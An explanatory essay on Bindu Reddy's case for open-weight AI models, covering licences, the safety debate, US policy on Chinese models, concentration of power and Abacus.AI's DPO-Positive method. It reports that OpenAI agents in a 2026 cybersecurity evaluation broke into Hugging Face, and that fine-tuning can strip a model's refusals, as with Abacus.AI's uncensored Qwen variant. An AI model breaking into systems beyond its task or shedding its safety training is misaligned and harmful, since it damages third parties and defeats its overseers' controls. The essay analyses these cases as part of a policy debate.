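# Bindu Reddy's case for open-weight AI models

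## Who Bindu Reddy is and what she means by open source

Bindu Reddy is the co-founder and chief executive of Abacus.AI, a San Francisco company that sells AI assistants and agents to businesses and individuals. She is also a persistent advocate of AI models that anyone can download, rather than models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep on their own servers and sell access to. She has joined a dispute over whether developers should publish powerful AI models. Supporters say publication increases competition, makes users less dependent on suppliers and lets outsiders examine the models. Opponents say that once strangers have copies of a model, its developer cannot take it back or stop them from misusing it.

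Her background is in products rather than research. At Google she was head of product for Google Apps, which included Docs, Spreadsheets, Slides, Sites and Blogger, according to TWIML's *Bindu Reddy*, a biography on a machine-learning podcast's site. me.sh's *Bindu Reddy* dates that job to between 2005 and 2009. She then co-founded Post Intelligence, a deep-learning company that made services for social media influencers, which Uber bought in 2017. She next joined Amazon Web Services as general manager for "AI verticals". Her organisation there launched Amazon Personalize and Amazon Forecast, which let companies build their own deep-learning models without much expertise. She has run Abacus.AI since 2019, according to Zonebourse's *Bindu Reddy*.

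Her profile on X, where she had about 192,000 followers in spring 2026, describes her as an "open source AI zealot". The phrase may be recent, since the copy that the analytics site SuperX stored that spring has only her job titles and an advertising line for Abacus.AI. It also overstates her position. In the interview *In Conversation*, on the technology site GeekWire, she told White "I'm not dogmatic about this" and named a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, as her first choice for the hardest reasoning.

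### What a downloader gets

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and they then determine how it responds to users. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

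The developer of a closed model never releases that file. Customers send text through an app or a paid API (an interface through which one program calls another) and get text back. The developer sets the price, writes the terms of service, and can alter or retire the model at any time. The computer scientist James Landay argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-weight models aren't enough* that "a closed frontier model behind an API is the ultimate walled garden." He worries about lock-in, because the longer customers stay, the more of their history the supplier holds and the harder it is for them to leave.

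Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, so confidential documents stay on site, and can keep the same version for as long as they want. They can study its internals directly. They can also fine-tune it, training it further on new data to change its behaviour or improve it at a task. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe* that the results can range from a customer service bot to an automated cyberattack. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that a developer trained in, and Abacus.AI has itself published a version of Qwen, Alibaba's Chinese model, with the refusals removed.

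But running the largest open-weight models takes hardware that most people don't have. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model of 816 billion parameters that runs on a desktop, but that desktop is two Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. In *Smaug Agentic 2.8T*, Abacus.AI (2026) evaluated its own fine-tuned version of Kimi K3 on a dedicated server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Most people who use a model of that size will therefore rent it from a hosting company, much as they would rent a closed one, but they can choose the host. Willison counted seven companies already offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, though most of them still charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output.

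### Open weights are not quite open source

In software, "open source" means that the human-readable code is public, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. An open-source AI model in the strict sense comes with its weights and also the code and information about training data that others would need to rebuild it. A model is called open-weight if only its weights are published. Published weights are closer to a finished program without its source code, because people can run them and a skilled person can modify them, but nobody can tell from them how the developer made the model.

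People in the industry routinely blur open weights and open source. When Meta released a small model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026, Hugging Face called it "open source" in the headline of *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, Saini (2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who runs the advocacy group OpenUK, agreed that the licence was truly open source but said the model was not fully so, because Meta had kept back the training data and code. Meredith Whittaker is harsher. In *Reframing Impact* (2026), she calls the borrowed term "narrative arbitrage" because people assume that AI labelled open source decentralises power and invites scrutiny, as open-source software arguably did, when the properties behind those virtues do not carry over cleanly.

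Reddy blurs the distinction between open source and open weights. KDnuggets' *Bindu Reddy* quotes her calling Kimi K2.5 "The Best OSS Model In The World" (OSS is short for open-source software). Moonshot is more careful, and Willison credits it with consistently calling K3 "open weight". Reddy's loose usage does not affect most of her argument, because the weights alone provide low cost, control and independence from a supplier. It does matter for her claim to White that open source lets a company "truly understand" a model's workings and limitations. With the weights, outsiders can test a model far more thoroughly than through a paid interface, but without the training data they cannot check what it learned from, which is a good part of understanding it.

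### The main models and their licences

Licences are a second complication, because a model that is free to download can still come with conditions on its use. MIT and Apache 2.0, the most permissive licences in common use, were originally written for software and impose almost no conditions.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did the most to spread permissive licences. It switched from a custom licence to MIT with its R1 model, and many other Chinese developers then adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 during 2025, according to Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026). DeepSeek V4 is still under MIT, according to Build Fast with AI's *Best open source AI models August 2026 full collection* (2026). The Chinese technology group Alibaba licenses its Qwen models individually, and the largest Qwen3.8 model, at 2.4 trillion parameters, has a custom licence.

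Moonshot's Kimi licence has moved furthest from permissive terms. The K2 licence of July 2025 added one condition to the MIT licence, which was that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2". The K3 licence is much stricter for companies that sell access to models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3.

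The French company Mistral has written a similar idea into its licence. On 29 October 2026, it published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model of about a trillion parameters, under an adapted MIT licence that lets people use the model freely unless they sell hosting for it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*).

The American company Meta became known in this field for Llama, a family of downloadable models under Meta's own custom licence. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes as proprietary and a clean break from Llama. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August. The far larger Muse Spark Open followed in October, under a new licence with nearly every restriction that open-model developers complain about. According to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and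 closed* (2026), products must display "Built with Muse", companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate licence, and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. These terms also cover the model's outputs and derivative models. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

By late autumn 2026, a model's size predicted its licence terms better than whether its developer was Western or Chinese. Developers released small models freely and attached commercial terms to their biggest ones, with DeepSeek V4 as the main exception. In September, Brand and Lambert had seen Western developers loosening their licences while the leading Chinese ones tightened theirs, but Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 don't fit that pattern. Several of the commercial terms apply to firms that resell access to models, which is Reddy's business.

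### Her argument and her business

Reddy argues that open models are the safer course, more democratic and better for innovation. On safety, she says that OpenAI once considered GPT-3 too dangerous to release, yet far stronger models are now free to download and "There has literally been no danger whatsoever!" She worries instead about the United States falling behind China. She considers open models more democratic because they put AI in the hands of people who cannot pay large monthly bills, and prevent a few companies from controlling it as Apple and Google control mobile app stores. She thinks they are better for innovation because developers anywhere can adapt them and build on them. She also predicts that open models will soon catch up with closed ones, and told White that they would likely match Opus 4.5 within six months.

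Reddy has a financial interest in the case she makes for open-weight models. Abacus.AI's subscription product, ChatLLM, costs $10 a month and offers more than 100 models, including the closed Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Abacus.AI's *Open-Source Generative AI*. The company's software divides a job into subtasks and sends each to whichever model suits it, choosing among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and others that Abacus.AI has fine-tuned itself. A business like this makes its money from the difference between what subscribers pay and what the models cost. At Kimi K3's list price, a million tokens of output cost more than a month's subscription, so Abacus.AI saves money whenever a cheaper model can handle a request well.

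Abacus.AI also builds on open-weight models. In September 2026 it announced the Smaug line, a set of models fine-tuned from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, whose original training other companies had paid for (*Abacus.AI Launches the Smaug Line of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). *Introducing the Smaug Line* gives the cost of running agents through long loops of work as a reason for making them. Open models presumably also give Abacus.AI more bargaining power with suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell directly to the customers it wants.

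But Abacus.AI also needs the suppliers of closed models, because subscribers pay partly to reach the best of those models through one account. When Reddy praises Opus 4.5, she is praising something she sells. An advocate of open models who admits that a closed one is better would normally be speaking against her own interest, but Abacus.AI's router earns money either way, so her admission is weaker evidence than it seems. "Don't put all your eggs in one basket" is sound advice to a business, but it also describes her product. The company would suffer if one closed supplier got so far ahead that nobody needed a router, so she has a commercial reason to tell customers that this will not happen.

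Reddy's financial interest does not show that she is wrong. Others can independently measure whether published weights have caused harm and how far open models trail closed ones. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that companies with no router to sell are turning to open-weight models for the same reasons she gives: lower cost, more control and the chance to fine-tune. Because of her interest, her claims should carry less weight where her word is the only evidence, as with her impressions of how fast the gap is closing or Abacus.AI's own test results. Her interest may also explain why she emphasizes cost and supplier power, which her company deals with every day, more than the harm from a misused model, which would mostly fall on others.

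### Where her views are on record

Reddy has set out her position in fragments, mostly on X, where she had written about 17,600 posts by spring 2026. The posts are first-hand and dated, so they are the best evidence of what she predicted and when, but they are short, often joking, and seldom give reasons. The two most viewed posts that SuperX has stored are on other subjects. One is a defence of Elon Musk from October 2024, with 51 million views, and the other is a complaint about CNN from that November, with 31 million.

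The longer statements are promotional. KDnuggets, a data-science site, published its article in February 2026 under the label "Sponsored Content". The article praises her throughout and quotes her without dates or links, so readers can't tell when she said any of it. White's interview is the fullest account of her reasoning, but White never challenges her on a weak point, and according to a disclaimer at the end, GeekWire's newsroom and editorial staff had no part in it. Both pieces are good evidence of the position she wants to be known for, but they don't show that it is right. Quotations from either are weaker evidence than a dated post.

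The interview, which contains her six-month forecast, also has no date. In it, she talks about the most important benchmark "in 2026" and treats Kimi K2.5 as the best open model and Opus 4.5 as the best closed one, the same pair she names in the KDnuggets article. That places the interview in early 2026, probably close to February, so the six months would have ended around August 2026.

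## Whether open models are safer

Reddy argues that OpenAI once withheld a language model as too dangerous, that far stronger models are now free to download, and that the predicted disasters have not happened. She concludes that the warnings were wrong and should not delay the next release. She told White that she was "initially sympathetic to AI safety concerns" but that events had not borne them out. She now worries that American labs will be "paralyzed by hypothetical scenarios" while their competitors publish.

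KDnuggets printed her blunter "no danger whatsoever" remark in February 2026, but she probably made it around 2023. In it she says that OpenAI refused to release GPT-3 "three years ago", and OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020. The best downloadable models in 2023 were far weaker than today's. But she gave White the same argument in early 2026, so it is fair to test it against the models of 2026.

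According to KDnuggets, Reddy recognises dangers including deepfakes, misinformation and biased algorithms, but believes large corporations will deal with them to protect their market position. That reasoning suits closed models better than open ones. A company that runs a model on its own servers can lose customers if people abuse it, and can also stop the abuse. The developer of a downloadable model cannot control other people's copies, and a stranger who modifies one may have no reputation to protect.

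### What OpenAI held back, and why

The model that OpenAI withheld over fears of misuse was GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and would publish only a much smaller version. It cited "concerns about malicious applications" and listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. The words "too dangerous" come from press coverage, such as the Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI's Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020), and do not appear in the announcement.

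OpenAI was also less sure than Reddy's version suggests. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it might be wrong, and expected some researchers could reproduce the model. It wanted time for a discussion about what AI researchers should publish. It then released larger versions in stages. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by the time OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, and it had found no malicious use of the versions already out. OpenAI published the full weights in November 2019 and, in its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, offered the process as a test case for developers of future powerful models.

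OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 through an interface instead of publishing the weights. Sales would pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few outsiders could have used them. And an interface would let the company respond to misuse, whereas with an open-source model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

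Reddy conflates the two episodes. OpenAI did cite safety both times, but for GPT-3 it was one of three reasons. More importantly, OpenAI had warned of spam, fake news and impersonation, and the absence of a catastrophe does not refute those warnings. People also misused GPT-3. After selling access for two years, OpenAI wrote in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

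GPT-2 would be a better example for Reddy. Others copied it within months, OpenAI eventually published it, and the company did not find the abuse it had feared in its own monitoring.

### What a run without disasters can prove

Reddy's observation that open models have so far been released without a disaster does not show whether they are harmless at any level of capability or become dangerous once they can do some particular thing, such as guide an amateur through making a pathogen. If there is such a threshold, every release below it would also pass without a disaster.

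The lack of a catastrophe from past open releases is some evidence that they are safe. Anyone who expected a catastrophe from a model like GPT-3 was wrong, and deserves less trust next time. If each release carried a 10% chance of disaster, the probability of getting through thirty of them unharmed would be about 4%, so thirty releases without a disaster would be good evidence that the chance is below 10%. That is little reassurance if the disaster is a pandemic. The calculation also assumes that the next model resembles the previous thirty, and people argue about the next model because it can do things the others could not.

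A better measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. OpenAI reasoned roughly this way in May 2019, when it decided to publish a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It judged that this version carried a higher risk of misuse than the smallest one but a substantially lower risk than the full model, and it noted that many others could already train something similar.

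Marginal risk supports Reddy's case on most releases, since a model weaker than one already on the internet gives a criminal very little. It supports her case less on the strongest open models, which make an ability available to everyone for the first time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach this point only about four months after closed models. Also, if developers compare each release only with the one before, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody assessed.

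How much an ability adds also depends on who lacks it. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, by a supporter of open source, objects that forecasts of AI's near future leave out open models, which reach governments and groups that could never train such a system themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI overtaking humans within a few years, replied that few groups want to build a super-virus. He wrote that he would become "a lot more concerned" if someone could show him, say, ten groups that wanted to and lacked only the know-how a language model could supply, but nobody in the exchange named any.

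The lack of mass-casualty attacks using open models so far could mean that very few people want to cause mass death, or that the models have been too weak to help those who do. The difference matters to Reddy's argument because only the first explanation gives any reassurance about stronger models.

### The better case for openness

Other advocates make arguments that do not depend on the future resembling the past. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, makes one of the fullest in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can build one that is incapable of doing harm. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep almost everyone away from the full model and offer them a restricted service. But the weights are only a file, and people who badly want them will resort to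 bribery, blackmail or theft. Howard argues that restriction therefore leaves the most ruthless groups with the full model and most potential defenders without it. He would regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

EleutherAI, a group that set out to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, argued in *Why Release a Large Language Model* that publication would enable more safety research on such models. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 industry letter hosted by Microsoft, adds that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers'.

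Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, thinks AI may soon be very dangerous but considers open weights the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier lab, during testing of a new model or through a mistake by someone with access. One employee with the wrong motives could leak a closed model, which is only a few terabytes of data. He says open models come out after testing, and after similarly capable closed models have been on sale for some time.

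Reddy herself hardly makes this safety case. She told White that open source lets a company understand its models, but she was talking about a business examining its own tools, not researchers checking models on the public's behalf. Her warning about "dangerous monopolies" concerns prices and terms of service more than single points of failure. She does not argue in either the interview or the KDnuggets article that closed weights leak or that defenders need open models.

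The analogy with open-source software is the weakest part of the fuller case. When someone finds a security flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers fix the code and users install the update. Fixing a model may require the developer to retrain it, and anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep it. The point about theft is sound but limited, because closed weights, even if they can be stolen, are still harder to get than weights on a public web page.

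### What a developer gives up on release

The industry letter's signatories concede to critics that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them on release and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. If a company finds that its closed model helps people do something terrible, it can close their accounts, tighten its filters or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, it can only delete its own copy and ask others to delete theirs.

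The company may not even find out, because the conversations happen on other people's machines. Hosting companies, which run the largest models for most users, could watch for abuse, but a government or a well-funded criminal group can buy its own machines.

Safeguards inside the model do not solve the problem either. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an essay opposing California's proposed AI safety law, SB 1047, acknowledges that no known defence stops fine-tuning from removing an open model's safety training. Abacus.AI's own version of Qwen, which lacks the refusals, is an example of such fine-tuning.

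Sanfilippo suggests that once models become dangerous in fields like biology, developers can leave certain branches of science out of the training data, a safeguard he prefers to refusals. He thinks users could not easily supply the missing knowledge themselves, because only a limited amount of text fits into a prompt. The method would probably work less well against hacking, which draws on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

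Dario Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019. He is now chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with models such as Kimi, so his commercial interest is as plain as Reddy's. His position is more moderate than his opponents often suggest. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denies that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban. His primary concern is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he says this danger is the same whether or not the weights are public.

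*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that where Amodei objects to open weights, he does so because developers find it hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for open and closed models alike. He also disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp*. The advocates' case relies heavily on that claim, and whether it is true probably depends on the field. In cybersecurity, a model that finds a flaw can help to fix it, but a model that helped someone design a pathogen would not thereby produce a vaccine or get it to anyone.

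Critics can oppose publishing the next model's weights without being confident that it is dangerous, because a developer can end a mistaken delay at any time but cannot take back published weights. Sanfilippo objects that delay also does harm, since slower progress in medicine means that people die who might have lived. He is right that caution has drawbacks, but medical researchers can already use a closed model through its interface, so withholding the weights hinders them much less than halting development would.

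### Closed labs and cybersecurity in 2026

The advocates' best evidence comes from a closed developer. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. No outsider had downloaded anything. Sanfilippo calls the incident "a joke", but thinks the way it happened shows where to expect the first serious accident.

Reddy has a good point about closed labs, but the break-in does not make open models safer. Developers of open models also have to test them, and could lose control of them in the same way. If OpenAI had published the weights of the model involved, anyone could have run the same agents with less supervision. Investigators at least know whom to ask for records after an accident inside a company, but they might not know after an attack by agents running on a stranger's computer.

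Sanfilippo thinks restricting access to models is already doing harm in cybersecurity. He writes that open-source maintainers outside special access programmes miss bugs they could otherwise find, while attackers will get access to frontier models anyway or train open-weight models further. He gives no examples. His point about maintainers supports giving defenders wider access, but a developer could do that through an interface without publishing weights. His point about attackers helps the critics, because it assumes that attackers can adapt open-weight models for their own use.

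### Washington and the industry letter

The American government took up the question in July 2026 because of Kimi K3, whose performance rivalled that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. On 20 July, Axios reported that the Trump administration was looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The options included cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) noted that a ban on files anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce.

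The industry letter followed on 24 July. It began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI had joined by the next day, when Xinhua published *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The version on Microsoft's site has more than 200 names, including Google and Amazon but not Anthropic or Abacus.AI.

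The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms". Reddy's own argument is similar and has the same flaw. Regulators can recall most products after someone demonstrates harm, but by then people already have copies of an open model's weights, which regulators can't recall.

No ban on Chinese open-weight models followed, and Congress has instead concentrated on the government's own use of AI. In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described two proposals that had not yet become law. A House bill would stop federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models by ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, or models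 substantially derived from theirs. The Senate provision would apparently cover Abacus.AI's Smaug models, which are derived from Chinese ones.

By November, officials were discussing a milder measure for the private sector. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It would apply to firms such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. Two House committee chairmen are also investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. One of them, John Moolenaar, welcomed the disclosure plan and said risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own machines.

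All these measures depend on where a model comes from, so an American developer could publish a more dangerous model than any of Moonshot's without breaching them. Amodei's proposed tests would cover that case. Sanfilippo disagrees with Amodei about China and open weights, but he also thinks no company should decide alone whether its model is safe. He wants an international body of experts to decide.

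## Whether open models spread power and speed innovation

Reddy's political argument begins with dependence on suppliers. In GeekWire's *Bindu Reddy, CEO of Abacus.AI*, she warns that a business using only closed models is "at the mercy of providers for pricing, terms of service, and strategic decisions". She values open models for the control they give businesses. According to KDnuggets, she also suggests that people run small models on their personal computers to keep their data private and rely less on large technology companies.

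In June 2026, the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). The models have since come back on sale, but anyone whose product relied on one of them would have needed a replacement at once. This supports Reddy's case, because nobody can switch off a copy of Kimi K3 on a customer's own server in that way.

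Reddy compares AI companies to the owners of mobile app stores. Apple and Google decide which apps most phone owners can easily install, and take a share of many sales. She fears that a few AI companies will gain the same position between developers and their customers.

The comparison is only partly right. Most phone owners use one app store, but a business can send different requests to different models, and Abacus.AI sells a router that does this. Lock-in comes more from stored history and connections to other software, which publishing weights does little to change. Google publishes Android's core code but still runs the store where most Android users outside China get their apps. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly instead proposes open protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. It argues that these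 protocols open the market whether or not a model's weights are open.

### Computing power, data and distribution

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, accepts much of what Reddy says about control. She told the AI Now Institute that it can be useful to reuse a model, adapt it, or run it on site where confidentiality matters. Signal uses a small open model to find faces in photos so users can blur them.

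Whittaker objects that even with open-source AI, "you still need huge amounts of data, labor ...", and a few firms hold most of these. The same firms have the distribution networks and economies of scale, and they set the standards that everyone else works with. She thinks claims about openness distract people from remedies for this concentration of power. She had made the case at greater length in *Nature* in 2024 with the researchers David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West. They concluded that openness lets outsiders examine AI systems and build on them, but does not by itself make power less concentrated.

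The evidence on who can train models mostly supports the critics. Abacus.AI has raised more than $90 million, yet its Smaug models start from weights that Chinese companies trained. If a company with that much money builds on other companies' models, few of the students and entrepreneurs Reddy talks about will train their own.

Running a large model also takes computing power, and Moonshot did not have enough. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had outrun its capacity, according to Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It was already planning to publish the weights, which would let other companies serve the model on their own machines. Publication therefore made users less dependent on Moonshot, but it moved the work of running the model to other companies with plenty of chips.

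Reddy says open AI will help people who cannot afford "$1,000/month API bills", but they could not afford to run K3 either. Renting an eight-chip server like the one Abacus.AI used would cost more than $5,800 a month if it ran around the clock, even at $1 an hour per chip, which is well below what cloud companies charge. Users who pay by the token instead can get about 67 million output tokens for $1,000 at Moonshot's list price, before any charge for input.

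Small models are a better answer to Whittaker. Qwen3.8 27B has about a hundredth as many parameters as K3, and Abacus.AI says in *Open-Source Generative AI* that its own version fits on a single graphics processor. In August 2026 the Qwen model scored 52 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index of AI ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind a 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, calls it "truly astonishing". Someone with a good desktop computer can use a model like this without paying any AI company, although Alibaba still decides whether there will be another.

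So Reddy is right that open weights give users more suppliers to choose from and, with small models, let them do without one. But hardly anyone gains the means to train a model like Kimi, as Whittaker points out.

### American labs and Chinese models

Reddy argues that American labs that stay closed will lose the world's developers to China. She told White that American labs need to "wake up before the window closes". Developers use models that are cheap and that they can adapt. As more of them build on Chinese models, the tools and expertise for those models grow, which attracts still more developers.

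In the interview, she predicts that if the United States falls behind in AI, China will attract the world's talent, the dollar will weaken as a reserve currency, American venture capital and stock markets will suffer, and the United States will no longer be the primary superpower. In KDnuggets' more extreme version, the dollar stops being the reserve currency altogether, the markets collapse, and China becomes the only superpower, with an automated military and economy.

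There is good evidence that developers are building on Chinese models. *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reports that every competitive open coding model tried by Sourcegraph, an American maker of programming tools, traced back to a Chinese lab. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and opposes much AI regulation, which it blames for the lack of competitive American open models, but the finding fits what other companies have done since. In November, the American company Cognition announced a coding model trained from a base model by Moonshot, a Chinese lab, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. In early 2026, Reddy herself recommended only Chinese open models: Kimi and GLM for coding agents, DeepSeek for everyday use and Qwen for fine-tuning.

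The evidence for the consequences is much weaker. Reddy does not explain how the popularity of free models would bring down the dollar, whose position also depends on trade, debt markets and trust in American law. She also treats losing developers as the same as losing the lead in AI, though an American lab can have the best model in the world without publishing anything. If it did publish the weights, Chinese labs could download them too, and she does not address how that would affect the American lead.

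American labs also have different incentives. Moonshot had too few chips to serve its customers and a small share of the world market, so it gained from letting others host its model. A company that already has customers and chips would be giving competitors a product it could sell itself. Some American companies have still moved in Reddy's direction. Fortune (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted after DeepSeek's success in January 2025 that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. OpenAI published two open-weight models that August. Meta followed in October 2026 with Muse Spark Open, though its licence makes it less attractive to build on than many Chinese models.

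Reddy's political and national arguments are in tension. If downloading a model frees its users from its developer, then an American company running Kimi on its own servers has little to fear from Moonshot, and China gains little influence over that company. But if building on Chinese models does give China lasting influence, then downloading a model frees users less than she says.

The two can be partly reconciled. A company can keep using its current version, but it will want the next one to stay competitive, and Moonshot decides whether to publish that and on what terms. Smaug Agentic, which Abacus.AI built on Kimi K3, inherits K3's stricter licence. Reddy asks for capable American open models, which would satisfy both of her arguments. In the meantime she advises businesses to use Chinese models, which adds to the following she warns about.

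Abacus.AI has shown that a foreign developer's influence over a published model has limits. *Open-Source Generative AI* reports that Smaug-Uncensored, the company's version of Qwen without the refusals, raised the share of factual answers to politically censored questions from 44.9% to 90.3%, while scores on a hard science test stayed level. The company ran this test itself and used another language model as the judge. The result still suggests that an outsider can undo much of the censorship they know about, but it is weaker evidence about biases that nobody has thought to test for.

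### Smaug-72B and a fault in preference training

Smaug-72B, a model from Reddy's company Abacus.AI, makes her claim about innovation easier to examine. The company released it in February 2024, having fine-tuned it from a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Arka Pal and colleagues at Abacus.AI described the method in *Smaug: Fixing Failure Modes of Preference Optimisation with DPO-Positive*. The method corrects a fault in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of teaching a model which answers people prefer.

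DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A flaw in this method is that its objective can improve even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, for example if that answer's probability falls by half while the rejected answer's falls by 90%.

This happens most easily when the two answers are nearly identical, such as two solutions to a sum that differ in one digit. Pushing down the bad solution also pushes down the text it shares with the good one. DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was before training. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, give a formula that comes to this for a single pair:

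loss = −log σ( β(a − b) − λ · max(0, −a) )

Here *a* is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's new probability to its old one, and *b* is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly the gap between *a* and *b* counts, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Without the last term, the formula is ordinary DPO.

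In the example above, *a* is about −0.69 and *b* about −2.30. With the Bielik team's settings, β = 0.05 and λ = 2.5, the ordinary DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.65, so training continues in the wrong direction. With the penalty, the loss rises to about 1.83, which pushes the model back towards the good answer. If the preferred answer has become more likely, *a* is positive and the penalty is zero.

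Other researchers have confirmed the fault and shown that it can be serious. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" over "Never" in reply to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. They also used DPO to train a version of Meta's Llama 3 to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

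Razin and colleagues found that removing training pairs whose answers were too similar, as measured by the model's internal representations, preserved refusals more effectively than adding a term to the training loss that rewards the preferred answer. They class DPO-Positive, Abacus.AI's remedy, with the methods that add such a term. Abacus.AI had identified a real problem and offered a workable fix, but improving the data seems to work better.

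The Bielik team's work is better evidence for Reddy's case than Smaug-72B itself, because a small group built on other companies' work to serve a language that the largest developers had little reason to put first. The team, a Polish collaboration between an open-science project and an academic computing centre, started from a 7-billion-parameter model by the French company Mistral, chosen partly for its permissive licence. They enlarged it to 11 billion parameters and trained it further on Polish text. Its score on a set of Polish tests rose from Mistral's 38.8 to 58.1. The team then tried several kinds of preference training and adopted DPO-Positive, a method from an American company.

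This work depended on both published research and open weights. The Polish team learned the method from Abacus.AI's paper, and developers of closed models can publish papers too. But the team needed Mistral's weights to apply the method, and Razin and colleagues needed downloadable models to track how the probabilities changed during training.

### Doubts about the leaderboard

Smaug-72B became known for its place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. It was the first open model to average more than 80% there, according to *Smaug Agentic 2.8T*. VentureBeat (2024) presented it as part of a wave challenging "the dominance and monopoly of the big tech companies".

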